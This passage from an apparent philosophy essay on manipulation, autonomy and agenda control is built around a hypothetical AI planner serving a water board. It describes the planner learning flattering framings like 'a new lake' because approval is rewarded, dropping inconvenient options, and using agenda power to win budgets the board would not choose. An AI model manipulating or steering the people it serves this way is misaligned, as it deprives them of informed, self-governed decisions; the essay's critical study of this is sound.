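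These arguments help the farmers less than they might hope. Baron still requires a manipulator to have an aim. Jessica Pepp and colleagues note in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) that Manne also suggests Joan's gifts would not be manipulative without some manipulative end, possibly an unconscious one. If Baron and Manne are right, people can have manipulative aims they don't know about, but it doesn't follow that something with no aims could manipulate.

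A planner trained on approval rates is a good test of whether unintended framing can be manipulative. Suppose the supplier sells its planner to several hundred water boards. For each plan, the planner drafts several accurate descriptions, shows different versions to different boards, records which plans they approve, and then uses the more successful wordings more often. Boards approve 48% of dams when the text mentions "flooded farmland" and 61% when it mentions "a new lake". After a few thousand menus, the planner mentions "a new lake" in its descriptions of nearly every dam. Nobody at the supplier chose the phrase, and the planner may have no beliefs about what board members think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase some targeted behaviour. The website could easily end up with features that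 we would call manipulative if a human had chosen them deliberately.

One response is that manipulation requires intent, so the planner has not manipulated anyone. Susser and colleagues build intention into their definition, which reserves the word for something people do to each other. The drawback is that if the same sentence misled two boards in the same way, only the board whose sentence came from a human copywriter could complain of manipulation.

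Another response is to drop the requirement. Some definitions describe only the effect on the target. Anne Barnhill's, for example, covers direct influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals, in ways that are typically not in that person's interest. Pepp and colleagues show that such definitions cover too much. In their example, Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement, mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, feels afraid and steps around it. The mud has caused a false belief and a groundless fear, but it hasn't manipulated her.

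Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that an influence counts as manipulation only if the tendency to have that influence partly explains why the behaviour or feature occurs. The mud fails this condition because Jane's fear of cracks doesn't explain why the mud looks like one. Joan's gifts meet it because their tendency to make relatives feel guilty helps explain why she gives them. The planner's "new lake" also meets it, because the planner uses the phrase as a result of its tendency to move boards towards approval. If the planner wrote "lake" only because engineers use the word in their reports, the phrase would fail the condition even if it had the same effect on the board.

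The condition thus separates accidental framing from framing that persists because it works, regardless of what anyone intended. This undermines both of the supplier's defences. But it is only a necessary condition for manipulation. A clear table of costs might also survive training because it wins approvals, and that alone would not make it manipulative. To condemn "new lake", the farmers must also show that the phrase distorts the board's view of the dam, for instance by drawing attention away from the farms.

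Pepp and colleagues think the most promising course is to ask which concept of manipulation would serve us best, and they favour one that doesn't require intent. They don't insist that people already use the word this way. Part of their case is that a law based on intentions would require officials to make fallible judgements about what was in someone's mind. An inspector could, however, find out what a planner's training rewarded.

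They also consider treating "manipulative" as loose talk, as someone might say that a washing machine had decided to play pranks. Calling the planner manipulative would then bring its developers under moral scrutiny without implying that the planner has a mind. Nyholm takes a related view in another chapter of the same book. He treats manipulativeness as a moral vice, and says current technology is not a sophisticated enough agent to have it. But a machine can do some of what manipulators do, just as a robot can smile without feeling anything, and he calls such influence "manipulation-like". He adds that people and machines can manipulate together, as when a company designs, monitors and updates a system that does most of the manipulating.

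Calling the planner's influence "manipulation-like" doesn't answer the farmers' question of whether it gives them the same grounds for complaint as a human manipulator's would. Nyholm's point about teams is more useful here. The planner has no intentions, but the supplier intended to get approvals, built a system for that purpose and kept it running.

### Carelessness about reasons

Michael Klenk thinks philosophers have looked for the wrong thing in manipulators' minds. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that what matters is their failure to care whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes her more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. An argument can do this, but so could a photograph of a flooded valley or a display of emotion.

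Klenk states the requirement as two conditionals, and an influencer who violates either one manipulates:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- If the influencer had chosen a given method, that method would have revealed reasons to the target.

Klenk's example of a school cafeteria shows how his account differs from Noggle's 1996 definition, on which manipulators try to make people fall short of an ideal. A manager who wants pupils to eat more salad puts it where they are most likely to take it. He isn't trying to make them think badly or want the wrong things. Klenk still counts this as manipulation, because the manager chose the position for its effect and doesn't care whether it shows anyone a reason to eat salad. For Klenk, an influence is either manipulative or not, but whether it is wrong depends on the context,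 and lovers and parents often manipulate harmlessly.

The planner trained on approval rates violates the first conditional. It would have kept using "new lake" as long as boards kept approving, even if the phrase had told them nothing useful about the dam. We can usually only guess what a human influencer would have done in other circumstances, but a supplier could test its planner. It could have readers judge how well each wording helped them see the case for and against a dam, and check whether the planner ever gave up a less informative wording that won just as many votes. Klenk suggests that researchers could use causal models to assess manipulation in this way.

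Klenk's account has a surprising consequence, which he accepts. Suppose a politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it because he has found that these arguments win votes. Klenk says the politician manipulates the voters. By the same reasoning, a planner that learned that full and honest cost tables win approvals would manipulate any board it showed them to. Klenk could reply that the tables are honest only by luck, since the planner would stop showing them if they stopped winning approvals. That is a good reason not to trust the planner next time, but a weaker reason to say that it manipulated a board that received accurate tables, understood them and voted on their contents.

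Calling a machine careless is also problematic, because carelessness usually means showing less care than one should. In discussing Baron's view, Pepp and colleagues remark that a rock shows no concern for anyone, but that its concern is insufficient only if something requires it to have more. Someone who thinks a planner has no duties may say the same about it.

The supplier does have duties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that the fault lies there. On this view, an algorithm would be manipulative when, and because, its designer took too little care to stop it from influencing people in manipulative ways. In the water board's case, the supplier made approval the only measure of success, although it is well known that flattering descriptions help sell things. It could have tested whether members understood the plans after reading the menu, and penalised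 wordings that left them confused about the farmland. Because it didn't, the planner could learn that confusing members helped win their approval.

This answer avoids the question of whether machines have minds, but it depends on someone having been careless. If the supplier took every reasonable precaution and the planner still found a misleading phrase that nobody could have foreseen, then on this view there was no manipulation. Under Pepp and colleagues' condition, the farmers could still call it manipulation, because the phrase would have survived for the same reason as before. The difference matters for the remedy, since we can use an account based on the designer's care to identify whom to blame, but a regulator relying on one based on the influence could withdraw the phrase without blaming anyone.

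### Menus that adjust to each reader

So far, the planner has learned only what persuades boards in general, but it could also learn what persuades each member. Susser calls a system that tailors choices to each person an adaptive choice architecture, and the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls the results "hypernudges". Websites have adapted to their users since the late 1990s, but companies now have much more data about each person and better tools for analysing it.

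The defence that framing is unavoidable is weakest when the framing is tailored to each person. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, but she doesn't have to rearrange the shelves for every customer. Similarly, the water board's AI planner could give all members the same page. If it writes a different page for each member, its supplier has to justify the differences on other grounds.

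Susser worries particularly that people stop noticing technology once they are used to it. He borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's example of a person hammering, who attends to the nail and notices the hammer only if something goes wrong. Designers often aim for the same effect in software, because users want to get on with what they are doing. Susser argues that people therefore make a growing share of their decisions through systems they no longer notice, which leaves them open to manipulation.

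His best example is the taxi app Uber. The app used to show drivers a coloured map of demand and the exact extra pay available in each area. In October 2015, Uber kept the colours but removed the figures. Drivers had learned to head for the red areas, and the new map encouraged them to keep doing so without showing what they would earn. A planner could do something similar by spending a year ranking plans beside their full costs and then showing only the ranking.

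However, people can stop noticing a tool and still know that it influences them. Newspaper readers pay little attention to the layout, but most of them know that an editor chose the front page. The argument also applies better to frequent users. An official who approves fifty AI proposals a day may well stop noticing the format, while a board that chooses a reservoir once in a generation has less opportunity to form that habit.

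Susser proposes that designers sometimes make a system less smooth so that users notice it, that companies disclose what their systems aim to do and how they do it, and that a strict duty of care govern how anyone designs and manages algorithmic influence. For the water board, the first remedy could simply mean highlighting every passage that differs from the other members' copies.

Sunstein sees an opportunity in the same technology. A nudge that helps people on average can miss those who need it most. In research that Koralus cites, warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people without that problem, who disliked the labels. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI*, Sunstein suggests that AI could fit its help to the individual. A choice engine might warn only people who would benefit, and still leave the decision to each person.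 It could explain interest rates to the board member who finds them confusing and skip the explanation for the treasurer. Sunstein recognises that such systems might serve illegitimate aims, manipulate people or add biases of their own, and he calls for continuing vigilance.

Koralus asks whose agent the choice engine would be. A health agency might show smokers gruesome pictures, but few smokers would buy an assistant that did so. He concludes that personalised versions of many official nudges make sense only if someone other than the user has a large share of control over the AI. Personalisation also makes that control harder to check. If one person sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience on which to base a debate about the policy. Koralus argues that personalised nudges are therefore a problem for Sunstein, who wants nudges to be open to public scrutiny.

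Koralus also worries about what people would fail to learn. A planner's menus reflect its model of how the world works, so a board that sees only those menus seldom weighs the merits of plans that the model rules out. People also discover some of their values by making decisions. If an AI helps with nearly all of those decisions, it may shape the standards they would later use to judge its help.

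He still thinks refusing that help would be a mistake. Modern life already raises more questions than people can think through, and those who decline AI assistance will often compete with others who accept it, so they risk losing agency, by which he means the ability to act effectively. Those who accept it risk losing autonomy, because the priorities that guide their choices come less and less from themselves. The water board faces a small version of this dilemma, since it can't compare 400 plans unaided and whatever narrows them to three may be steering it.

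Koralus's solution is to build AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. A tutor raises questions that a student has overlooked and lets the student answer them, so any change of mind is the student's own. He contrasts this with a food delivery app that tells a hurried customer which dishes are most popular nearby. The customer orders one for fear of missing out, although popularity would not have mattered to him if he had stopped to think. Koralus wants AI to help people reach judgements that they would still hold after considering an appropriate range of further questions.

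But someone still has to decide which questions to ask, which is also framing. Koralus admits that a tutor's own opinions guide the choice of questions, and that a sophist can look much like a philosopher. He therefore requires the AI to seek the truth. A planner trained on approval rates would not meet that requirement, even if its supplier redesigned it to ask questions. If boards tended to vote against the dam after being asked whether they would still want it once they had counted the farmland, the planner would learn to stop asking that question.

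## Is a choice made under manipulation still the chooser's own?

Suppose the planner has stopped asking about the farmland and the board approves the dam. Even if the farmers prove that the planner manipulated the board members, the vote may still express what the members want. The members may have wanted a dam all along, or they may learn that a well-chosen phrase swayed them and still be content with the result. Whether the choice is theirs depends on what makes any choice a person's own, which philosophers address in theories of autonomy.

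*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes the common core of most of these theories as self-government with two conditions. The first, competency, requires abilities such as memory, planning and self-control. The second, authenticity, requires that a person's motives and values are truly her own. Philosophers disagree mainly about authenticity. Their theories are about individuals, so we can apply them to the board's members one at a time.

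### What makes a motive someone's own?

Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 answer starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. One addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, so when he takes it, he acts on a desire he has disowned. Another is happy to have the craving, so he acts on a desire he endorses. Frankfurt later added that the endorsement must be wholehearted, and he denied that it matters how a person came to have the desire.

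By this standard, approving a plan isn't enough to make the choice one's own, because a person can accept an option without accepting what moves her to accept it. If the member whose town once ran out of water votes out of fear, but thinks fear should not decide public questions, her vote is not fully hers. The treasurer is moved by the dam's low cost and is glad to be, so his vote is his own, even if the planner mentioned the cost first because doing so wins approvals.

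Buijsman and colleagues call such accounts static because they assume that a person formed her values authentically. Gerald Dworkin, who held a view similar to Frankfurt's, tried to solve this by requiring "procedural independence", meaning nothing has subverted the person's ability to reflect. If the planner has spent a year training the treasurer to ignore everything except cost, his endorsement no longer counts. But Dworkin's condition is hard to apply without a way to tell which influences subvert reflection and which improve it, and drawing that distinction is close to the dispute over how to define manipulation.

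In 1991, John Christman argued that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. She must not have resisted its development when she paid attention to it, or must be someone who would not have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be able to reflect on this without deceiving herself. Suppose the board members learn that they read about "a new lake" because boards approve more dams when the text uses that phrase. One member had walked the valley, knew what the lake would cover and doesn't mind. Another had pictured sailing boats and now feels foolish, so by Christman's test his enthusiasm was not his own. A third is angry about the wording but still wants the dam. She is a hard case for the 1991 version, since she would have resisted the influence but doesn't reject its result. Christman's later work suits her better, because he asks there whether someone feels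 alienated from a desire when she reflects on its history.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed their 1998 account to explain moral responsibility, but Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, also treat it as an account of autonomy. It requires that a person can respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Someone considering a demanding career, for example, should respond to both the rewarding work and the lost time with family. Members who would have rejected the dam at twice the price are responding to cost. If they would have approved it whatever they read about the farms, something has narrowed the range of reasons that can move them. If a planner leaves out the farms altogether, the members can still respond to reasons but don't have this one to respond to. The account therefore detects damage to someone's judgement better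 than it detects gaps in her information.

Relational theorists such as Marina Oshana think autonomy also depends on a person's standing among other people. In one of her examples, a man willingly becomes a slave and stays content with his decision. He might meet Frankfurt's and Christman's conditions for autonomy, but Oshana denies that he is autonomous because someone else now has the power to decide how he lives.

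Buijsman and colleagues describe a real system that raises this issue, NarxCare, which predicts whether patients who request opioids might be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licence or face prosecution. A doctor may sincerely agree with NarxCare about a patient and still have little power to act differently. The water board would be in a similar position if a ministry cut the funding of any board that departed from the planner's ranking. A drawback of Oshana's view is that it mainly concerns whether people's lives are autonomous, and applies less to single decisions. Members who would have picked the dam even without the ministry's threat could reasonably resent being told that the choice was not theirs.

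### The argument from self-authorship

Susser and colleagues draw on these ideas to argue that manipulation deprives people of authorship. They start from the philosopher Joseph Raz's ideal that people should "make their own lives", in everyday decisions as well as momentous ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous person acts towards ends she has chosen, for reasons she recognises and endorses as her own.
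2. Manipulation alters how a person decides without her being conscious of it.
3. It can therefore lead her towards ends she has not chosen, or to act for reasons that are not her own.
4. So manipulation undermines her autonomy.

The first premise may seem too demanding, since people often act from habit or feeling. Susser and colleagues reply that a person only has to be able, in principle, to reflect on her motives and endorse them. They also count emotions and convictions as part of deliberation.

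The step to the third premise depends on the difference between open and hidden influence. Members who know that the planner puts low costs first can take this into account when they explain their votes to themselves. If they don't know, their explanations may be wrong. A member may believe that she chose the dam for its reliability when she chose it because of the image of a lake.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is harmful even if it leads to a good decision. They imagine someone who has struggled all his life against a bad habit that suddenly vanishes. He would be happy, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. They think a well-meaning manipulator who gets a man to eat better and work harder has a similar effect, leaving him better off but no longer able to understand himself. They also quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture, even if a decorator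 would do it better, because he wants his home to reflect his own taste.

The same isn't quite true of a water board, since nobody needs a reservoir to reflect the board members' taste. If the members were tricked into choosing a better plan than they would have chosen unaided, residents might prefer that plan. But the members have a reason to want the plan to reflect their own judgement of what the region needs, because they were appointed to exercise that judgement.

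### Does the manipulated person still choose?

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators usually don't take away their targets' ability to choose, but rely on it. The planner can't vote for the dam, so it needs the members to. Second, autonomous people would have no good reason to reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by methods we could fairly call manipulative.

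The encyclopedia suggests a reply to each part. A false belief may leave someone's values and reasoning intact, but it makes her less able to achieve her chosen ends, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy. If the members want to protect farming and approve the dam because they think the valley is scrubland, they have made a choice, but it works against their own end. As for romance, a defender of the link with autonomy can say that the manipulation an autonomous person would accept is not the wrongful kind.

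The first reply is convincing when the planner has misled the board about the facts. It is weaker when the members knew about the farms and the word "lake" merely made them think less about the farms. The second reply risks being circular unless we can identify wrongful manipulation without already knowing what an autonomous person would accept. Still, Buss's example doesn't fit the board well, because people who are dating expect some charm from each other, while a board that asks for the cheapest secure water supply doesn't expect it from the planner.

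Manipulation can even help people carry out their own decisions. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It would have been better to help her without manipulation, but the encyclopedia suggests that he may have briefly undermined her autonomy while increasing it overall. Similarly, if a planner frightened the members into voting to keep a drought policy that they had adopted after long debate, the policy would be fully theirs, but that vote would be less so.

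Manipulation can also wrong someone without making her choice less her own. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives the Kantian objections that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. A supplier who tries to manipulate a member who has firmly made up her mind fails to respect her, but her vote is as much her own as before.

### An app that its user endorses

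Klenk and Hancock object to the inference from manipulation to lost autonomy. They accuse Susser and colleagues of assuming that manipulation reduces autonomy by definition, just as bachelors are unmarried by definition. If the link is instead empirical, showing that a planner is manipulative doesn't show that it has reduced anyone's autonomy. Researchers would have to investigate that separately, just as we have to look at bottles to find out how many are plastic.

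Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its creator, Johannes, cherishes autonomy and wants to free people from convention. The app reminds users of their goals, points out how social expectations may have shaped those goals, and gives users chances to revise them, drawing on users' own motives and on what its algorithm classifies as good reasons. Cordula, a keen user, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional to her, and concentrates on training for a triathlon. She has reflected on these changes and endorses them, and she responds well to reasons, so she seems autonomous by both Christman's standard and Fischer and Ravizza's. Klenk and Hancock nevertheless think that the app has an overpowering and illegitimate influence on her, and that she seems manipulated.

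It isn't clear that Cordula is manipulated. She uses Breakthrough because of what it does, so Susser and colleagues could say its influence isn't hidden. Johannes also doesn't obviously fit Klenk's definition of a manipulator as someone who doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons, since he built the app to reveal them. Our unease about Cordula may come from her dependence on a single adviser, or from a suspicion that the algorithm's standard for a good reason has replaced her own.

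Susser and colleagues could instead claim only that manipulation usually undermines autonomy. This is all their argument strictly supports, because its third premise is only that manipulation "can" lead people away from their own ends and reasons. But they would then have to give up their claim elsewhere that manipulation always carries a harm, which they trace to its effect on autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock also give a more general argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about Cordula. If a board member endorses her vote, we can ask how she came to endorse it and whether her grounds are her own, then ask the same about those grounds, and so on without end. Manipulation could enter at any step. A theory that required every step to be free of it would make autonomy much too hard to achieve, so a usable theory has to tolerate some manipulation at earlier steps.

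Frankfurt avoids an endless series of endorsements by saying that a person need not keep endorsing her endorsements if she is satisfied with the one she has. A skilful manipulator, though, would leave her satisfied. Christman also avoids the regress, by requiring only that she wouldn't reject the influence if she considered it properly. But she has to consider it by some standard, and manipulation may have shaped that standard too.

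This problem is manageable for a single vote. The members formed their values before they saw the planner's menu, and they can use those values to judge how the planner influenced them. After ten years of its menus, they might not have an independent standard for judging that influence.

### Reasoning well from someone else's menu

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo thinks that manipulators use a person's ability to reason for their own aims, even when they mean well, so reasoning carefully may not protect her. Someone who manipulates a friend into achieving the friend's own goal still imposes his own aim that she achieve it, and doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

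Many nudges work because people decide by simple rules, such as taking the first option that is good enough. Critics worry that such rules bypass good reasoning. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) replies that a simple rule can be a good one in the right situation, provided that the person can set it aside when she sees reason to. For example, someone who knows little about the options can sensibly leave a default in place if an expert chose it, but not if a salesman did.

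Parmer then imagines a grocer who puts snacks with high profit margins by the entrance and less profitable ones by the tills. Many customers take the first snack they like well enough. Suppose the snacks by the entrance are worse than the others and cost about the same, and the grocer's profits give customers no reason to buy them. The customers are reasoning well, and nothing prevents them from looking further, but they leave with worse snacks because the grocer planned it that way. Parmer thinks this is manipulation and that the grocer has wrongly exerted control over the customers.

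The customers' motives could also be entirely their own by Frankfurt's or Christman's standards. The grocer's plan works better if they are, because customers who are happy with their motives have no reason to reconsider. Parmer concludes that the customers still guide their own actions, which is one part of autonomy, but that the grocer undermines their autonomy in some other respect.

The example also shows the limits of Parmer's conditions for responsible nudging. A responsible nudge should prompt people to use a rule that suits the situation, involve their own view of what they have reason to do, and leave them able to override it. The grocer can meet all of these conditions with his display and still use his customers' reasoning for his own ends.

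The water board has a stronger complaint against the planner than shoppers have against the grocer. Some readers will doubt that the grocer does anything wrong, because shoppers know that shops want to sell things and can always look elsewhere in the shop or walk to the tills. The board uses the planner to serve the board's ends, and it can't find the plans that the planner dropped.

A careful board would look further than the first plan that seemed good enough. It might score each option from −1 to +1 on every relevant feature and choose the one with the highest total, which is another rule that Parmer discusses. With enough features, and enough correlation between them, these simple tallies can predict an option's quality better than regression analysis. Suppose the planner's menu compares plans on the first four features below, and nobody mentions the fifth.

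| Feature | Dam | Desalination |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the board | +1 | −1 |
| Supply in a drought | +1 | +1 |
| Construction jobs | +1 | 0 |
| Speed of building | −1 | +1 |
| **Total from the menu** | **2** | **1** |
| Effect on farmland | −1 | +1 |
| **Total with farmland** | **1** | **2** |

The members add up the scores correctly and choose the dam, but the same method would have led them to choose desalination if the menu had included farmland. Checking their reasoning alone would not reveal the omission. Someone who approves an option therefore can't show that the choice is her own just by reasoning well from the menu. She also needs some reason to think that the menu includes what matters to her.

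### Does framing invalidate a patient's consent?

Surgeons face a practical version of this problem because they need a patient's valid consent before operating. Framing can raise doubts about that consent even if nobody has manipulated the patient. She might agree to an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate, but would have refused if told it has a 10% death rate. It is hard to see why her consent should count for more than the refusal she would have given to the same facts.

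Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that if a patient agrees to surgery under one description but would refuse it under an equally informative one, her consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may go ahead. Her agreement suggests that she has waived her right not to be operated on, but her readiness to refuse suggests that she has not. Eric Chwang replied in 2016 that framing, like ignorance, can invalidate consent but can be remedied, so a patient susceptible to framing can still give valid consent once her doctors have eliminated its effect.

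The lung-cancer experiment gives a rough idea of how many patients Hanna's argument might apply to. In it, 18% preferred radiation after reading survival figures and 44% after reading mortality figures. If reading survival figures instead of mortality figures only ever moved people towards surgery, 18% would choose radiation and 56% surgery whichever figures they read. The choices of the other 26% would depend on the wording. Hanna's argument would apply only to this 26%, but a surgeon who uses one wording can't tell which patients they are.

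One remedy is to give every patient both sets of figures. This may not remove the effect entirely, because one set still has to come first, but it would let the surgeon see whether a patient's preference is stable. If the patient changes her mind each time she hears the other description, Hanna's problem remains.

Even then, she may not have lost much ownership of her choice. If she is nearly indifferent between the treatments, either would serve her ends about equally well, and the wording has only broken a tie. A hospital has to treat consent as either valid or invalid before it can operate, but ownership can come in degrees, and it matters how far the framing moved someone from what she would otherwise have chosen. If a description tips the water board between two plans it values almost equally, the members lose less ownership of the choice than if it wins their approval for a plan they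 would otherwise have ranked far below the others.

### How repeated use can change skills and values

So far, the members have brought their own judgement and values to the menu. Buijsman and colleagues worry that people who regularly use AI to help them decide may gradually lose both.

People can use a tool competently only if they can tell when to question it. Radiologists know that an MRI image will be inaccurate if the patient breathes during the scan, and they can see this happening. AI systems seldom give such clear signs of failure. Users therefore may not know when to rely on a system's advice and when to question it, even if they know the system's average accuracy.

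Buijsman and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose situation is close to the water board's. She uses an AI system to cut 250 applicants to five or six for interview. She is committed to treating everyone fairly, but such systems tend to worsen human biases. Even if she treats everyone on the shortlist fairly, she may have acted against her own values without knowing it.

Skills may also fail to develop. In a study of peer review that Buijsman and colleagues cite, AI prompts helped students give relevant and original feedback. When the researchers removed the prompts, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. This suggests that people can perform well with AI support without learning to do the task themselves, though the study did not examine long-term effects or show that the students had lost an ability they once had.

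Changes in values are harder to notice. People's values change for many reasons, and philosophers disagree about which changes are authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose as a basic condition that the person must be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise, she can't judge whether it fits with who she is.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased toward one side. Participants tended to adopt the model's view, both in their posts and when researchers asked for their opinions afterwards. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model noticed its bias, and 30% of those who disagreed. In another study, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system went on making more errors after they stopped using it.

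These experiments measured opinions and errors soon after people had used an AI system. Buijsman and colleagues go further and hypothesize that years of use would change someone's deeper values. If they are right, the regress problem would be more serious. Members who had spent years reading menus that listed only the board's own costs might come to believe that other people's costs were not their concern. They could then learn exactly how the planner had influenced them and see nothing to object to.

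Buijsman and colleagues suggest several remedies, though they acknowledge that many lack empirical testing. Designers could have a system warn users about cases unlike those in its training data, or add pauses that encourage users to reflect on their values. People could regularly practise the task without AI. Giving people and AI separate tasks can also help. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system assessed the images independently, and a patient went for further tests if either raised a concern. This improved detection, and the radiologist kept practising the skill.

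The water board could adapt this approach by having members write down what they care about, and rank any plans they already know of, before they open the menu. This would give them a record of their views before the planner influenced them. The board needn't preserve every skill. Buijsman and colleagues think that losing some ability to write code unaided may not matter if a programmer achieves more with an AI assistant, but they worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

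### How much ownership can framing take away?

Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may be a matter of degree. The political theorists Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Imagining disclosure can also help us estimate how far the choice was still the members' own. If they had learned before voting how the planner chose its wording and what it left out, they might have voted for the same plan for the same reasons, for the same plan for different reasons, or for another plan.

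A member still owns her vote if learning about the framing would change neither the vote nor her reasons for it. The member who had walked the valley owns her vote, even if the planner wrote "a new lake" to win it. Members can also own a vote that follows a default, as long as the default is openly explained and they feel free to change it. Some framing even increases ownership. If the planner mentions the farmland first because boards tend to overlook it, members who care about farming are more likely to vote in line with their own ends.

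A frame reduces ownership if it supplies reasons a member would not endorse, or hides something she would have given weight to. The member who votes for the dam out of a fear she doesn't want to be guided by might have supported it anyway. If so, the plan serves her ends even though her vote does not express her reasons. By contrast, the members in the tallying example endorse the reasons they acted on, but one missing line led them to approve a plan they would otherwise have narrowly rejected. Their approval still reflects much of what they care about.

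Framing removes the members' ownership of a choice when little they care about supports it. If they value farming above everything else and approve the dam because the description led them to imagine an empty valley, they have voted against their own ends. Framing also removes ownership if it has made them unresponsive to reasons, so that they would have approved whatever plan came first. Years of influence on their values could do so too, but disclosure might not reveal this, since the members would judge what they learned by standards the planner had helped to form.

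Disclosure is also of limited use if the members have no real power to refuse. They might continue to support the dam after learning everything about the menu of options, but Oshana would still doubt that the decision was theirs if the ministry would have cut their funding for choosing another plan.

People who dislike a decision may be too quick to conclude that it was not the chooser's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dispute about *Phishing for Phools*, a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call a range of sales practices manipulative. The critic Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves, because Akerlof and Shiller seemed to infer manipulation from choices they considered irrational. The farmers could make the same mistake about the board. Even if they proved the dam was a terrible idea, the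 members might have chosen it for reasons entirely their own.

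## Does it matter who decides which options appear?

Suppose the farmers accept that the members chose the dam for reasons entirely their own. The descriptions of the three plans were accurate, nobody played on anyone's fears, and the members compared the plans without making a mistake. The planner could still have settled the outcome, because it decided which plans they compared. Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide which options come to a vote and in what order.

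### Changing the situation instead of the mind

Noggle distinguishes two kinds of manipulation using the case of Smith, who climbed a water tower to get a bed in a psychiatric clinic. Smith used psychological manipulation when he misled the police, and situational manipulation when he left the admitting officer no realistic choice. The situational manipulation worked even though Smith had told the officer in advance what he was going to do.

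Smith got his way by changing what the officer decided. Noggle points out that other tactics change the result while everyone decides as before. A party can win more seats without anyone voting differently if it redraws districts to pack its opponents' voters into a few of them. An AI planner could do either. Dropping leak repair from the menu may change what the members vote for, and rearranging their votes may change which plan wins even though their preferences stay the same.

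The political scientist William Riker called such tactics "heresthetic" in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), describing them as "structuring the world so you can win". Noggle is not sure that they belong in the same category as guilt trips and misleading advertisements. He compares psychological manipulation to a trick, which gets someone to pick one available option over another, and situational manipulation to a trap, which removes options. He suggests that people may object to the trap because it turns an administrative task, such as drawing district boundaries, into a source of power. Cutting 400 plans to three can also look like an administrative task.

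### A budget the board can only accept or refuse

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power someone gains just by controlling what is proposed. Economists often assumed that majority voting on a budget produces the amount the median voter wants, because rival candidates compete to offer it. Romer and Rosenthal supposed instead that one body, the agenda setter, makes the only proposal, and that voters must accept it or fall back on an existing arrangement. They had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who ask local voters to approve a budget and may sincerely believe that higher spending would benefit everyone.

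An AI planner with one strong priority would be in a similar position. Suppose the water board must set a yearly budget, in millions, for maintaining its pipes, and would ideally spend 50. If it refuses the planner's proposal, last year's budget of 20 carries over. The planner favours 100 because its designers rewarded it only for preventing bursts. For simplicity, suppose the board acts as one voter who prefers whichever budget is closer to 50. Last year's budget is 30 below that ideal, so the board will accept any proposal less than 30 above it, and the planner can obtain just under 80. If refusal would leave 40, which is only 10 below the ideal, the planner can obtain just under 60.

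For any fallback *q* below 50, the limit is 50 + (50 − *q*), or 100 − *q*. The planner could get almost 100 if refusal left the board with nothing, but no increase if refusal left the board with 50 or more.

Suppose the planner proposes 79, and everything it writes about that budget is true. The board is right to approve it, but gains very little, because 79 is only slightly closer to the board's preferred 50 than the 20 it would get by refusing. A longer menu needn't help. If the planner offers 79, 90 and 100, the board will still pick 79 however carefully it compares them, and it can't choose 50 unless somebody adds it to the list.

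Romer and Rosenthal show that the pattern holds as long as each voter has a favourite budget and likes other budgets less the further they move from it in either direction. Voters don't have to dislike an increase and a cut of the same size equally. When the fallback is below the median voter's favourite, lowering it further either raises the approved budget or leaves it unchanged. Voters may therefore be better off if officials can spend a moderate amount without asking them, because officials can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that a bill then before the US Congress, which would have reviewed federal programmes from a base of zero every five years, might give some agencies more power over their budgets.

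In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one first. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. If it is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new bridge even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. The voters have shown only that they prefer the expensive bridge to the old one, because the department never offered them a cheaper option.

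These results are theorems about idealised voters. When they published, Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing to test the model in Oregon, where the law based each school district's fallback budget on its spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Many districts had a fallback of zero, and the model predicts that they will spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal consider a single vote, but a real board that could send the proposal back might hold out for 50, if it could bear a year on 20 while it waited. They also assume that the agenda setter knows exactly what the voters want. This is less far-fetched for an AI planner, which could read ten years of minutes and estimate how much each member would accept. Finally, they assume that the law usually fixes the fallback, so the agenda setter can't make it worse. But a planner that chooses when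 to submit its proposal could wait until refusal would hurt most.

### When the order of votes picks the winner

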